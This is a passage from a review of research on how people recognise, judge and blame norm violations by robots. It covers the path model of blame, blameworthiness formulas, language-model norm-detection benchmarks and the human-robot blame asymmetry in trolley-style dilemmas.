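People may also react differently depending on which kind of norm a robot breaks. In *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot*, by Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 80 people each played 30 rounds of rock-paper-scissors with a robot, which broke a social norm in three of the conditions. *Oh F**k! How Do People Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?* (2025) summarizes what seems to be the same experiment, although it calls the game a card game. The robot insulted some players, cheated others and cursed in front of others. Players it insulted or cheated had bad feelings that lasted after the offense, while those who heard it curse were amused.

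Turiel's account would predict this pattern, since cheating is unfair and an insult hurts someone, while cursing at nobody in particular only breaks a convention. But the experiment wasn't designed to compare moral and conventional norms, and the acts differed in other ways. Cursing is funnier than cheating, for example, and people may not expect it from a robot.

People also sometimes judge the same act differently when a machine commits it. *Perceptions of violations by artificial and human actors* describes two studies that rewrote 18 stories about human wrongdoing, covering harm, unfairness, betrayal, subversion, degradation and oppression, with artificial agents as the offenders. Participants more often said that the machine had done nothing wrong, or a different kind of wrong. They were especially reluctant to see oppression or subversion, the two kinds that have most to do with rank.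 If a robot talks back to a head nurse, people may therefore find it faulty or odd, though they would find a junior nurse insubordinate for doing the same.

A cleaner experiment would hold the damage constant and vary only the kind of norm violated. *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot* (2021) proposes a similar design to compare moral failures with performance failures. A person and a robot search for targets as a team, and in some rounds the robot picks targets that lose the team 100 points. In one condition the points are simply lost, which should look like incompetence. In the other, the robot adds them to its own score, which should look like selfishness. After each round, before seeing the robot's result, the person decides whether to count it toward the team's score, and this choice measures trust. To test Turiel's distinction, researchers could add a third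 condition in which the robot loses the same points by ignoring an arbitrary rule about whose turn it is.

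## Recognizing and judging a norm violation

A robot may know every norm of a hospital ward and still fail to notice when somebody breaks one. If it does notice, it must judge whether anybody is at fault before it reports a nurse or reassures a patient. People settle questions of fault largely by talking, so a robot that works among them also needs their moral vocabulary.

### Words for norms, violations and responses

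Malle and Scheutz (2015) sort moral words into three groups. The sample words below come from Malle's *Integrating robot ethics and machine morality* (2015).

| Group | What it covers | Sample words |
|---|---|---|
| normative frame | norms and the qualities of people | fair, virtuous, obligation, prohibited |
| violation | the act and the person who did it | wrong, reckless, thief, knowingly |
| responses | what other people do about the act, and what the violator does | blame, reprimand, excuse, forgiveness |

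Malle and Scheutz credit the grouping to their own "initial research" but do not describe the method, so it is best taken as a sensible way to sort a word list. They want the list to be a starting point for text mining, in which a program processes large amounts of text and links new words to those on the list.

A robot would need these words to understand people as well as to speak. If a visitor says that somebody "stole" a blanket instead of "took" it, the robot can infer that the visitor sees a violation. People use far more moral words than a designer could enter by hand, so Malle suggests giving the robot a few prototypes and letting it treat similar words as approximations of them.

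Voiklis, Cusimano and Malle (2014), in *A Social-Conceptual Map of Moral Criticism*, looked for such prototypes among verbs of criticism. They started with 40 verbs from a thesaurus and dropped the rare and ambiguous ones, which left 28. Then 300 people read sentences of the form "He berated her for the bad thing she had done", one for each verb. Each person answered a single question about all of them, such as how intense his emotion was or how bad her offense had been. The verbs differed mainly in how intense the criticism was and in whether the critic confronted the offender:

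| | Mild | Intense |
|---|---|---|
| to the offender's face | point the finger, accuse, criticize | lash out, attack, berate |
| in private or to others | disapprove, find fault, object to | vilify, revile, slander |

A robot that hears that the head nurse berated a colleague can infer strong emotion and, more tentatively, a serious offense. But the participants had no context, and a short-tempered head nurse may berate people over minor offenses. Participants agreed far less about whether the criticism would improve the offender's behavior than about how socially acceptable it was. The average correlation between one person's ratings and the group's was 0.21 for improvement and 0.79 for acceptability. The verbs therefore give a robot little help in choosing the words most likely to change someone's behavior.

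### From a violation to blame

People can call an act wrong without explaining why, and others will often let that pass. They are much less tolerant of someone who says that a colleague deserves blame and can give no grounds. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, explain this by what blame does. It targets a person and can do that person real damage, so communities expect the critic to justify it. Their "path model" sets out the questions that supply the grounds:

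1. Did something violate a norm? It may be an act or only an outcome, such as a scratch on a car door.
2. Did a person or a group cause it? If a falling branch scratched the door, the owner may be angry but has nobody to blame.
3. Did that person do it intentionally?
4. If so, what were the person's reasons? Good reasons reduce blame to a minimum, and selfish or vengeful ones increase it.
5. If not, should the person have prevented it, and could they have? Both must hold before anyone assigns blame.

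Malle and Scheutz illustrate the fork with Sharon, who "took a t-shirt out of the store without paying". About 75% of people judge from this sentence alone that she did it intentionally. Malle and Scheutz then add one of two further sentences, and the model leads to different questions:

| | She was homeless and needed a shirt | She forgot to take it off in the fitting room |
|---|---|---|
| Violation? | yes, the store lost a shirt | yes, the store lost a shirt |
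| Did Sharon cause it? | yes | yes |
| Intentional? | yes, because "needed" gives a reason for taking it | no, because "forgot" implies an accident |
| Next question | Does her need justify the theft? | Should and could she have noticed? |
| Blame | depends on how far the community accepts need as a justification | probably some, since customers should check and checking is easy |

A robot that stopped at the second question would treat both Sharons alike, and one that asked about intention but not reasons would always judge the homeless Sharon more harshly. Malle and Scheutz expect a robot to disapprove more of stealing the shirt than of walking off in it by accident, and most people would probably agree. But their model also allows the opposite result. If Sharon had grabbed the shirt to stop a stranger's bleeding, she would deserve less blame than a customer who carelessly wore one home.

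Malle and colleagues tested the order of the questions in their own laboratory. In one experiment, people read about a bad event and could ask whatever they liked. They mostly asked what or who had caused it. If they knew that a person had caused it, they asked whether the act was intentional, and if they knew it was, they asked for the person's reasons. When the event was an accident, they asked about prevention, but also about background details that the model does not include.

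In another experiment, people read sentences such as "Eric broke Monica's arm", which most take to describe an accident, and judged how much blame Eric deserved. They then took longer to revise their judgment if they learned his reason for doing it than if they learned whether he could have prevented it. A reason implies that the act was intentional, so they had to reconsider his intention and go through a different set of steps to judge blame. This is decent evidence that people judge intentional and unintentional acts by different steps, although it comes from the people who proposed the idea.

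People often skip steps when they judge a norm violation. Someone who sees a teenager bump into a man, hold a wallet for a moment and run off does not stop to ask whether the act was intentional. People also make some assumptions before the event, such as that a rival group always does harm on purpose. Malle and colleagues also cite a finding that people who see rape as a sexual act, rather than as violence, assign more of the cause to the victim. A robot could pick up such assumptions from its training data. Some language models have rated certain groups as untrustworthy, and such a model might lean toward judging those groups' actions intentional before considering any evidence.

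Blame also requires a more precise judgment of intention than praise does. In *Asymmetric morality*, Guglielmo and Malle (2019) asked 182 students how much blame or praise people deserve for thinking about an act, intending it or doing it. On a scale up to 5, the blame ratings were 3.45 for thinking about a bad act and 3.75 for intending it. The praise ratings for good acts were nearly equal, at 2.81 and 2.79. The gap for blame is also small, but it suggests that a robot could assign praise with a less precise reading of people's mental states than it would need to assign blame.

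### Programs that compute blame

The path model gives the order of the questions. Malle and colleagues describe each answer as a probability that has to pass a threshold before the next question comes up, but they don't specify the threshold. Suppose a robot takes the 75% as its initial probability that Sharon meant to take the shirt. With a threshold of 0.7, it would go straight to her motives and might never find out that she forgot, while with a threshold of 0.9 it would keep checking whether she meant to take it.

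Wenji Mao and Jonathan Gratch built one of the better-known programs of this kind for virtual characters in simulations. It uses what the characters say and stored knowledge of their plans to infer who caused an outcome, who foresaw and intended it, and whether anyone was coerced. If a commander forces a soldier to act, the program can shift blame from the soldier to the commander. Its weakness is that people have to write down the knowledge of plans beforehand, which is feasible for a training exercise but much harder for everything that might happen on a ward.

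Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner took a more abstract route in 2018 and defined a degree of blameworthiness. It compares what a person did with something else the person could have done:

blame = (increase in the probability of the outcome) × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

N is a number larger than any of the costs, and the larger it is, the less the judge lets costs count as an excuse. If several alternatives were open, the blame is the highest value that any of them gives.

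Suppose that going without the shirt would cause Sharon 40 units of hardship and that N is 100. Taking the shirt raises the probability that the store loses it from 0 to 1, so her blame is 1 × (100 − 40) / 100 = 0.6. In the other version, suppose there was a 1-in-20 chance that she would walk out in the shirt unless she checked, and that checking would cause her no hardship. Her blame is then 0.05.

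The ranking looks right, but the figures depend heavily on N. With N at 50, the homeless Sharon's blame falls to 0.2, and with N at 1,000 it rises to 0.96. Somebody has to choose N, as with the weights in a planner that trades norms against each other. The result for the forgetful Sharon also depends on whether 1 in 20 is the risk she saw or the risk she should have seen.

The formula also has no term for obligation. Suppose a shop assistant and another customer both see Sharon leave in the shirt, and either could stop her by speaking up. Their silence makes the same difference to the outcome, and speaking up would take the same effort, so the formula assigns them equal blame. The path model would assign them different amounts of blame, because only the assistant has a duty to watch the stock. A designer could add a duty by hand, but then the robot would need a norm system before it could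 use the formula.

### Programs that detect violations

A robot has to notice a violation before judging it. People find noticing easy. Malle and colleagues report that people with autism and patients with damage to a brain area important for emotion can detect violations and tell different kinds apart. For a robot, noticing may be harder than judging, because the robot has to pick out the relevant event from everything happening around it and know which norms apply.

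Language models are good at recognizing norms and violations in short written stories. Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, tested five models on 30 stories about familiar norms, such as knocking before entering and not littering. The characters kept or broke the norm, and bystanders praised them, scolded them or did nothing. Each model answered eight questions per story, including what the norm was and whether anyone had violated it. GPT-4o did best, answering 98.75% of the 240 questions correctly. It scored 92.5% on the same stories drawn as four-panel comic strips.

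These models are now old, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes. But the test was also easy, since each story was about 100 words long and contained one well-known norm. GPT-4o also wrote the stories and drew the strips, which may have given it an advantage. All five models had more trouble with complicated cases, such as a bystander who scolds other bystanders for not objecting.

*VideoNorms* (Varimalla, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 15-second clips from American and Chinese television shows. Gemini 2.0 Pro proposed a norm for each clip and judged whether the characters followed it, and three annotators from the show's culture corrected its entries. They changed 18% to 26% of the entries for the American shows and 42% to 53% for the Chinese ones. The annotators agreed with each other on 54% of the American items but only 14% of the Chinese ones, so the task itself was part of the difficulty.

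The researchers kept 542 items on which people largely agreed and gave them to seven smaller video models. The models did worse on the Chinese clips and had more trouble citing gestures and facial expressions as evidence than citing words. Larger models were no better at classifying the clips. The researchers also told the models which norm to check, which is help a robot would not have. Characters followed the norm in 83% of the Chinese items, so a program that always answered "followed" would have scored 83% on them without recognizing any violations.

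*CompliBench* (2026) tests how well language models judge whether an AI agent follows its guidelines in a long conversation, using dialogues with violations planted at known points. Even leading models were only modestly accurate. They objected too often to harmless turns and missed real violations, mostly because they misjudged what a guideline covered. A small model trained on the benchmark's data did as well as the leading models or better, including on subjects it had not seen. This suggests that specialized training can prevent some of these errors, at least when the guidelines are written down.

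False alarms matter more when violations are rare. Suppose a robot watches a ward where one act in a hundred breaks a norm, and it classifies 95% of both good and bad acts correctly. Out of 10,000 acts, it would catch 95 of the 100 violations but also flag 495 harmless acts, so about five in six of its flags would be false. The robot should ask a question before it blames anyone, and it can use the path model to choose its first question.

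None of these three tests measures how well a model judges blame. Chowdhury and colleagues also asked how bystanders reacted to the violator, but no test checks whether a model can tell what the violator intended or could have prevented. A model could score perfectly on all three and still blame both Sharons equally.

### Whether the judge needs feelings

Malle and Scheutz hold that moral judgment does not require emotion. Malle adds that researchers disagree about what emotion does in such judgments. Emotion may mark an event as important or motivate people to look for the cause. It may also bias them toward evidence that lets them blame somebody, in which case a robot without feelings would have an advantage as a judge.

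The strongest support for this position comes from studies of people with blunted emotions. One early study found that psychopaths could not tell moral violations from conventional ones, but later studies found that they could. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, who often show little empathy, can also tell them apart. However, these findings mostly concern detecting violations, and blaming takes more steps. Patients injured in adulthood had also learned their norms while their emotions were intact. Malle himself thinks feelings probably help people learn and enforce norms, and leaves the question open for further research.

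The psychologist Joshua Greene gives emotion a larger role. He argues that a quick aversive reaction leads people to reject direct physical harm, even when harming one person would save several, and that slower deliberation can overrule this reaction. Malle and colleagues cite a study that fits this account poorly. It measured skin sweating as a sign of emotion and found a response only in people who chose to accept the harm. They also point out that Greene's theory concerns whether an act is permissible, and that blaming someone for the act still requires information about causes, intentions and reasons, whether people process it through emotion or deliberation.

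A robot can work through the model's questions without feeling outrage, but people may take a flat tone as a sign of indifference. Malle and Scheutz suggest that a robot may need to scale the intensity of its criticism to the offense. This is delicate because, in the study by Voiklis and colleagues, people linked more intense verbs to worse offenses but also rated those verbs as less socially acceptable. A robot that lashed out over a serious offense would probably offend the people it was trying to satisfy.

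Pretended outrage could also mislead people about what the robot is. Malle similarly argues that sympathy should not be a script for winning trust. A robot could avoid this problem by stating how serious the act was and why the person is to blame, without claiming a feeling it may not have. For example, it could say, "That was a serious violation, and he did it on purpose."

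## How people blame robots

*Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable for the harm it causes?* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment in which 40 undergraduates each spent 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot. The session included a scavenger hunt with a $20 prize. At the end, Robovie scored the hunt wrongly and denied the student a prize they had won.

Some students accused the robot, Robovie, of lying or cheating, according to the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012). In interviews afterward, 65% said Robovie was to blame at least to some degree. They held it less accountable than they would a person but more accountable than they would a machine, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots*. The sample was only forty students, and blame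 "to some degree" can range from a mild complaint to an accusation of theft. But these students believed a robot in front of them had cost them money, whereas most experiments on blame ask people to judge a robot in a story.

### People who won't blame a robot

Some participants refuse to treat a robot as a proper target of moral judgment. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, call this moral disqualification. Asked to explain their ratings, these participants write that a robot has no moral compass, or that it only follows programs and its makers should answer for what it does. In three earlier US studies, 32.0% of the people who judged a robot disqualified it in this way, compared with 39 of 240 people (16.3%) in a Japanese study.

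The researchers suspected that the two countries see robots differently, so they ran the next experiment in both at once with matching materials. The gap shrank to 25.1% in the United States and 18.7% in Japan. The American participants were online workers averaging 37 years old and the Japanese participants were students averaging 21, so age may account for some of the remaining gap.

People are more willing to judge what a robot is permitted to do than how much blame it deserves. In the first Japanese study, 7.1% of participants disqualified the robot as a target of moral judgment when explaining what was permissible, and 15.4% did so when explaining their blame. This makes sense because a machine can follow a rule without much of a mind, but blaming it implies that it could have weighed its reasons and acted differently.

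Refusals also distort the averages, because people who think it is meaningless to blame a robot often give it a blame rating of zero. If a third of participants do that and the rest give 36 points on average, the robot's average is 24, and people look more lenient toward robots than they are. Komatsu and colleagues therefore searched participants' written explanations for refusals, checked the results by hand and excluded those participants. But nobody rejects a human as a target of blame, so this removes people only from the robot groups, which are then no longer quite random samples.

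### The runaway mining train

Much of the evidence comes from one story. In a coal mine, a repairman or an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" is inspecting the rails. Four miners are in a train that has lost its brakes and steering and will crash into a massive wall. If the repairman or robot flips a switch, the train will slow down on a side rail and the four will live, but the train will kill a miner working there with a headset on.

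Each participant reads one of four versions, in which either the repairman or the robot flips the switch or doesn't. In the 2021 version of the experiment, participants first say whether flipping it would be permissible. This is a norm judgment, which concerns what an agent should, may or must not do. Then they learn the decision and rate blame on a slider from "no blame at all" to "the most blame possible". Their blame judgment can also take into account the agent's reasons, as in the path model. Since each participant sees only one agent, the researchers compare the averages of separate groups.

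*Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reported the first comparison of how people judge a robot and a human facing the same moral dilemma, based on two online experiments with 316 people. Participants expected the robot more strongly than the human to sacrifice one person to save the others, and blamed it more if it didn't. They generally thought the human was allowed to make the sacrifice, yet blamed him more for making it than for doing nothing. Researchers call this difference in blame for the same choice the human-robot asymmetry.

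In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2016) added drawings, showing participants a human, a humanoid robot, a mechanical-looking robot or a stationary AI. The text about the two robots was identical. In the first of three experiments, people gave the mechanical robot 7.4 points more blame for doing nothing than for flipping the switch. They gave the humanoid robot 10.3 points less for doing nothing, and the human 20.1 points less.

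The researchers tentatively concluded that people judge a humanoid robot much as they judge a person, but the evidence is thin. When they compared the two robots directly, p was 0.11, so chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in nine. In the second experiment, with 941 people, they did not find the asymmetry for any robot.

The third experiment used a different story, in which the agent opens a chute and drops a heavy cart onto the tracks to stop the train. The asymmetry returned, but the statistical evidence for it was weak. With a drawing of the mechanical robot, the p-value was 0.08. With text alone, the reported p-value was 0.031, which matches a one-sided test of the reported statistic. The more usual two-sided test would give about 0.06.

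Komatsu and colleagues then tested whether the asymmetry would appear in Japan. They gave a translation of the switch story to 503 people there, and the chute story to Japanese students and American online workers. The table shows the average blame in the experiments that found the asymmetry:

| Experiment | Human acts | Robot acts | Human does nothing | Robot does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
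| 2016, switch, mechanical robot | 47.9 | 24.0 | 27.8 | 31.4 |
| 2016, chute, text only | 53.0 | 26.4 | 22.3 | 26.4 |
| 2016, chute, mechanical robot | 49.9 | 33.6 | 32.2 | 38.7 |
| 2021, switch, Japan | 38.3 | 36.3 | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| 2021, chute, Japan and US | 41.2 | 42.4 | 14.3 | 23.7 |

In every row, people blamed the robot 4 to 9 points more than the human for doing nothing. In 2016 people blamed the robot much less than the human for sacrificing the single miner, but in 2021 they blamed the two about equally. One likely reason is that the 2016 averages include the people who refused to blame a robot, and the 2021 averages don't. Including them makes it look as if people mostly forgive a robot for killing one to save four, while excluding them makes it look as if people mostly forgive a human for standing by.

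The 2016 paper reports the results with and without the refusers, and the asymmetry was about the same size both ways, so leaving them out does not create it.

### A small effect

Across studies with more than 3,000 US participants, the asymmetry averaged d = 0.25, according to a tally by Scheutz and Malle that Komatsu and colleagues cite. Here d is the difference between groups divided by the standard deviation of the answers. An effect of this size is small by the usual conventions, and the two groups' answers overlap heavily. In the 2021 chute experiment, the asymmetry was d = 0.15.

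The gap in blame for doing nothing was larger, at 0.36 across both countries. It was 0.42 in Japan and 0.24 in the United States, where it was not statistically significant. An effect this small will not show up in some experiments even if it is real, which may have happened in 2016.

An earlier Japanese study by Komatsu found no asymmetry. According to *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), neither the type of agent nor the choice affected how wrong people in that study thought the act was. This is weaker evidence against the asymmetry than it may seem, because the 2016 experiments found no reliable difference in judgments of wrongness among Americans either. The earlier study also differed from the American ones in several ways, which is why Komatsu and colleagues took such care over the translation in 2021.

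The largest collection of evidence is *People's judgments of humans and robots in a classic moral dilemma*, which Malle, Scheutz and colleagues published in *Cognition* in 2025. Chen and Xie's *The Alignment Target Problem* (2026) reports the paper's main result, which is that across thirteen studies, people held humans and robots to similar norms but blamed robots more than humans for choosing inaction. This corrects the 2015 paper, which claimed in its subtitle that people apply different moral norms to the two.

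### Why people excuse the human

The evidence that people apply different norms to robots and humans was never strong. The 2015 results could reasonably be read that way, since people who thought a robot had a stronger duty to save the greater number would blame it more for failing to do so. But in Komatsu and colleagues' reanalysis of the first 2015 experiment, 73.5% of participants called the sacrifice permissible for the robot and 65.4% for the human, a difference that chance could easily produce with only 127 participants. When Chen and Xie put the train story to 1,002 US adults in August 2025, 71.1% called the sacrifice permissible for the robot and 71.1% for the human.

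Komatsu and colleagues also looked separately at people who had said that opening the chute was permissible and then learned that the agent hadn't opened it. These people still blamed the robot almost 17 points more than the human, and the gap was nearly the same in both countries.

The explanation could now hold only if people think that the human *may* open the chute and the robot *must*, a difference that a question about permission would miss. Some people do judge permission and duty differently. Of the 333 people in Chen and Xie's study who called the sacrifice impermissible, 89 still said that the agent should make it. Slightly more people said that the robot should flip the switch than said that the repairman should (78.7% against 73.1%), but this difference wasn't significant.

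Norms did differ in Japan, where 50.6% thought the robot was permitted to open the chute and 39.7% thought the human was, while Americans made almost no distinction. The researchers had predicted this. They reasoned that people in Japan tend to keep the same relationships for life, which makes sacrificing someone harder to accept, and that this constraint hardly applies to a robot. Different norms may therefore contribute to the asymmetry in Japan, but they can't explain it in the United States.

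Komatsu and colleagues favor an explanation based on sympathy. People can easily imagine what it would be like for the repairman to kill a man by flipping a switch, and so understand why he froze. They find it much harder to imagine the robot's reasons, so they have no excuse to make for it. This fits the 2021 results, in which people judge the human more leniently than the robot only when he does nothing. It would also explain why a humanoid drawing might weaken the asymmetry, if people find it easier to imagine a humanlike robot's thoughts.

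But none of these experiments measured whether participants were imagining the agent's thoughts. Studies of drone strikes have come closer by examining how people justify an agent's decision. Chen and Xie's results suggest that people may care less about the distinction between killing and letting die when a robot is involved. When they had a language model sort participants' written explanations by theme, this distinction came up in 14.2% of explanations about the repairman but only 7.2% of those about the robot. The analysis was exploratory, and Chen and Xie call its results tentative.

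A third account holds that people blame a robot according to how much of a mind they see in it. Psychologists distinguish perceived agency, the capacity to plan and act, from perceived experience, the capacity to feel. Japanese participants credited robots with more of both than American participants did, so on this account the two groups should have blamed robots differently. But the asymmetry appeared in both countries, and the ratings of agency and experience did not explain why Japanese participants disqualified robots less often or gave them more permission to act.

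The 2016 drawings did not change people's ratings of robots' minds either, although the questions were about robots in general, not the one in the picture. In *Mixed evidence of a Moral Mind Heuristic in Zero-History HRI*, Banks found mixed evidence that people's judgments of a humanoid robot's mind, morality and trustworthiness rise and fall together. One of the tests had a robot physically present. How much of a mind people see in a robot probably affects whether they are willing to judge it at all, but so far it does little to explain why the robot gets more blame for standing by.

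If the sympathy account is right, it affects how people would judge a robot that can't reach its supervisor while a patient begs for a painkiller. A nurse who waited for permission could count on some understanding from people who know what it is like to fear making a fatal mistake. A robot that waited for the same reason might get less. This is a guess based on stories about runaway trains, which are very different from decisions about pain relief.

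### Robots that look almost human

Researchers in Helsinki found that people considered humanoid robots' decisions less ethically sound than the same decisions by a human or a conventional robot, according to Neuroscience News' *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception of the Morality of Their Decisions*. Participants read short stories about a trolley-like dilemma with a picture of the decision maker, which was a human, a conventional robot, a somewhat humanoid robot called iRobot or a very humanoid one called iClooney. The researchers call this effect the moral uncanny valley, after the unease that people feel when a robot looks almost but not quite human. The 2016 result, by contrast, suggests that people treat a humanlike robot as they would a person.

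*Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (Laakasuo, 2023) again found a moral uncanny valley for decisions to sacrifice one person for several. Participants condemned these decisions more when a creepy robot made them than when a human or a less creepy robot did. Unexpectedly, people approved most of creepy robots when those robots did nothing. This is nearly the reverse of the asymmetry in the mine, where people judge the robot more harshly for doing nothing. Laakasuo acknowledges that the results don't entirely match earlier ones.

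The two lines of research may be less contradictory than they look. The humanoid robot in the 2016 experiments was a simple comic-style drawing, while the Helsinki pictures included robots meant to be unsettling. A robot can be humanlike without being very creepy. Designers can't conclude from either line of research that a human face will make people fairer to a robot.

### Other decisions, other patterns

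The mine story sets saving more people against not killing anyone, so it can't show whether people want robots to count lives or to follow some other principle. *Innocence over utilitarianism* describes eight experiments with 3,752 people in which a robot or human had to choose whom to rescue, with no option to do nothing. Participants judged a robot more positively for rescuing one innocent victim of an accident than for rescuing two people who had caused it. When the victims were all equally innocent or equally to blame, they judged it more positively for rescuing two than one. People therefore don't think robots should always save the larger number. Chen and Xie cite a similar finding by Kneer and Viehoff, that when resources are scarce, people more often want an AI than a human to put fairness above total welfare.

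Outside dilemmas, the asymmetry can disappear. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that people blamed agents that violated norms more than agents that conformed to them, and that it made no difference whether the agent was a human or a machine. This fits the sympathy account if the agents did not face the kind of terrible choice that excuses the repairman, because observers have little reason to sympathize with a person who simply breaks a rule.

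In other cases, people judge machines less harshly. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) lists studies in which people were less outraged by discrimination when an AI was responsible, and others in which they blamed self-driving cars more than humans for accidents. Findings about cars also conflict. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites one experiment in which people blamed the automated driver less when it and a human driver both made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested. So it is not true in general that people blame robots more, though the claim holds weakly for a robot that lets several people die when it could have saved them by sacrificing one.

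Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, found in nine studies that people dislike having machines make moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, partly because they think machines lack a complete mind. This aversion is compatible with the asymmetry, since someone can object to putting a robot in charge of the switch and still blame it for letting four miners die. But it limits what designers can learn from the mine story, because the robot's authority is assumed and participants aren't asked whether they accept it.

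### Blame for the people behind the robot

Participants who disqualify a robot as a target of blame often blame its programmers instead. Chen and Xie examined how mentioning the programmers from the start of a story affects norms. Some participants judged the repairman or the robot, as in the earlier studies. Others judged a robot that the company's engineers had programmed, or the engineers themselves.

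| Whom participants judged | Sacrifice permissible | Sacrifice should happen |
|---|---|---|
| repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| robot programmed by engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Mentioning the engineers lowered support for the sacrifice by about 8 to 13 points compared with the plain robot. Every robot has engineers, so mentioning them changed what participants had in mind but not the facts of the case. Compared with the repairman, the drop was just as large for judgments of what was permissible, but smaller and not significant for judgments of what should happen.

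Chen and Xie offer two explanations. By programming the robot, engineers turn a tragic exception into a rule for all future cases, and people may dislike the rule more than the single act. Or people may object to leaving such a decision to a machine, and the word "programmed" reminds them that someone chose to do so. An experiment could separate the two explanations by having the company order its human repairmen to divert every such train. If support fell for the repairmen too, people would be objecting to the rule.

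The result complicates the use of surveys to collect norms for robots. Support for flipping the switch was 78.7% when the question was what the robot should do, and 65.3% when it was what engineers should program the robot to do. Both are majorities, but where opinion is more evenly split, the wording of the question could decide how a team programs the robot.

Meier and colleagues studied blame, which Chen and Xie did not ask about, and found that when people blamed one agent more, they blamed the other less, whether the agents were humans or machines. *The AI Double Standard* mentions studies in which people blamed service robots less than the companies that deployed them. But *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites the researcher Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator takes more than their share of responsibility for a machine's failure.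 On a ward, that operator might be the nurse who was on shift when the robot gave the wrong drug.

### From stories to real encounters

Researchers use stories to study decisions about life and death because they can't stage fatal accidents. Stories also let them change one detail and hold the rest constant. But small details of wording can matter as much as whether the agent is a human or a robot. In the first 2016 experiment, half of the participants read that the agent had to decide whether to "direct the train toward the single miner", while the other half read about directing it onto the side rail. The asymmetry disappeared in the group that read about the miner.

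Stories also describe what the robot is thinking. The robot in the mine "recognizes" that the miners will die and "decides" what to do, which grants it some of the capacities that the disqualifiers deny. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* shows the influence of such words. In an earlier version of its stories, people had rated a human as more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones. After the researchers removed the descriptions of mental states and clarified the question, people gave both robots and humans more praise and credited them with more intention when the consequences were good. Someone watching a real robot has to guess from its movements whether it noticed the danger.

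What people are told about a robot can also shape how they see it. Georgiou, Flanagan and colleagues (2025) varied the backstory about the abilities of robots and humans that did something wrong. Participants thought robots with emotional backstories had more moral knowledge than other robots. They thought humans had less moral knowledge when the backstory stressed cognitive abilities. The study measured perceived moral knowledge, not blame, but a hospital that introduces its robot as a warm companion may lead patients to hold it to a higher standard.

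The people judging the robot are also in different positions. Readers of the mine story are bystanders with nothing at stake, while the students who met Robovie were its victims. The players whom a robot cheated at rock-paper-scissors in the experiment by Yasuda and colleagues were victims too, and their bad feelings outlasted the game. Researchers could combine the two kinds of study by using harmless stakes. For example, a robot could be made to choose between letting four people in the room lose their prize money and taking the prize from a fifth, and a human could make the same choice in other sessions.

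The mine story states in advance what each choice will lead to, but people who judge a real accident already know how it ended, and they tend to overestimate how predictable that was. *Who is responsible?* (2025), a paper on blame for robot errors, describes this bias and also the serious social consequences that wrongly blaming another person can have. Blaming a robot probably has much milder consequences, since it has no friends on the ward and won't stop cooperating. If a nurse and a robot mix up two patients' pills together, their colleagues may find it easier to blame the robot. The mine story can't show this effect because the people judging it don't know the characters.

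## How justifications and explanations change people's judgments of robots

A nurse whom colleagues blame for a mistake can answer them, and a good answer may change their minds. In the mine experiments, neither the repairman nor the robot got to say anything. Suppose instead that the home-care robot gave its patient the painkiller while the connection was down, and the supervisor now wants to know what happened. The robot could reply in several ways:

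| Reply | What it does | What the robot could say |
|---|---|---|
| explanation | says why the act happened | "The patient asked for the drug, so I gave it." |
| justification | gives a reason why the act was right or acceptable | "The patient was in severe pain and the drug was safe. Waiting for you would have been worse." |
| excuse | grants that something went wrong but denies being fully responsible | "My connection was down, so I couldn't consult you." |
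| apology | accepts the fault and expresses regret | "I should have asked you this morning, before the pain got bad. I'm sorry." |

In the path model of blame, a justification concerns the agent's reasons, and an excuse concerns whether the agent could have prevented the violation. In an apology, the agent accepts the blame and tries to change what a supervisor expects next time. An explanation alone may reduce blame or increase it. For example, "The patient was noisy, so I sedated them" explains the act but makes it look worse. Many experimenters call all of these replies explanations, which makes their results harder to compare.

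### The pilot and the drone

People sometimes supply a justification on an agent's behalf. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Magar and Scheutz (2017) ran three surveys in which a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI agent had to decide whether to launch a missile at a terrorist compound. The strike would risk a child's life, but canceling it would risk a terrorist attack.

Of the participants, 72% were comfortable making moral judgments about the AI and 51% about the drone. These people applied the same norms to the machines as to the pilot, and more than 80% said that the agent should launch. But they blamed the pilot more for canceling than for launching, and blamed the machines about equally for both.

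Malle and colleagues think the difference comes from the chain of command. People accept a human pilot's decision to launch as justified because the military expects it, but a pilot who cancels doesn't have that justification. People less readily see a machine as part of a chain of command, so they don't grant it the same justification.

The human-robot asymmetry takes a different form here. In the mine, people were lenient toward the human who did nothing, perhaps because they could imagine why he froze. It should be at least as easy to imagine why a pilot would not endanger a child, but people blamed the pilot more for holding back, so sympathy can't fully explain the asymmetry. Still, in both cases people seem to find reasons for the human that they don't find for the machine.

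If the chain of command matters this much, telling people that a hospital robot acts under a doctor's standing orders should make them judge it more like a nurse. The drone figures should be read with some caution, because nearly half of the participants were not comfortable judging the drone, and those who did judge it may differ from those who judged the pilot.

### When the robot gives the reason

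A robot can offer a justification itself instead of leaving people to think of one. Malle and the psychologist Elizabeth Phillips found that a robot's justifications reduced people's moral criticism and preserved their trust, while its explanations did not. This makes sense because critics object to a broken norm, and only a justification addresses that objection. But a justification can also backfire.

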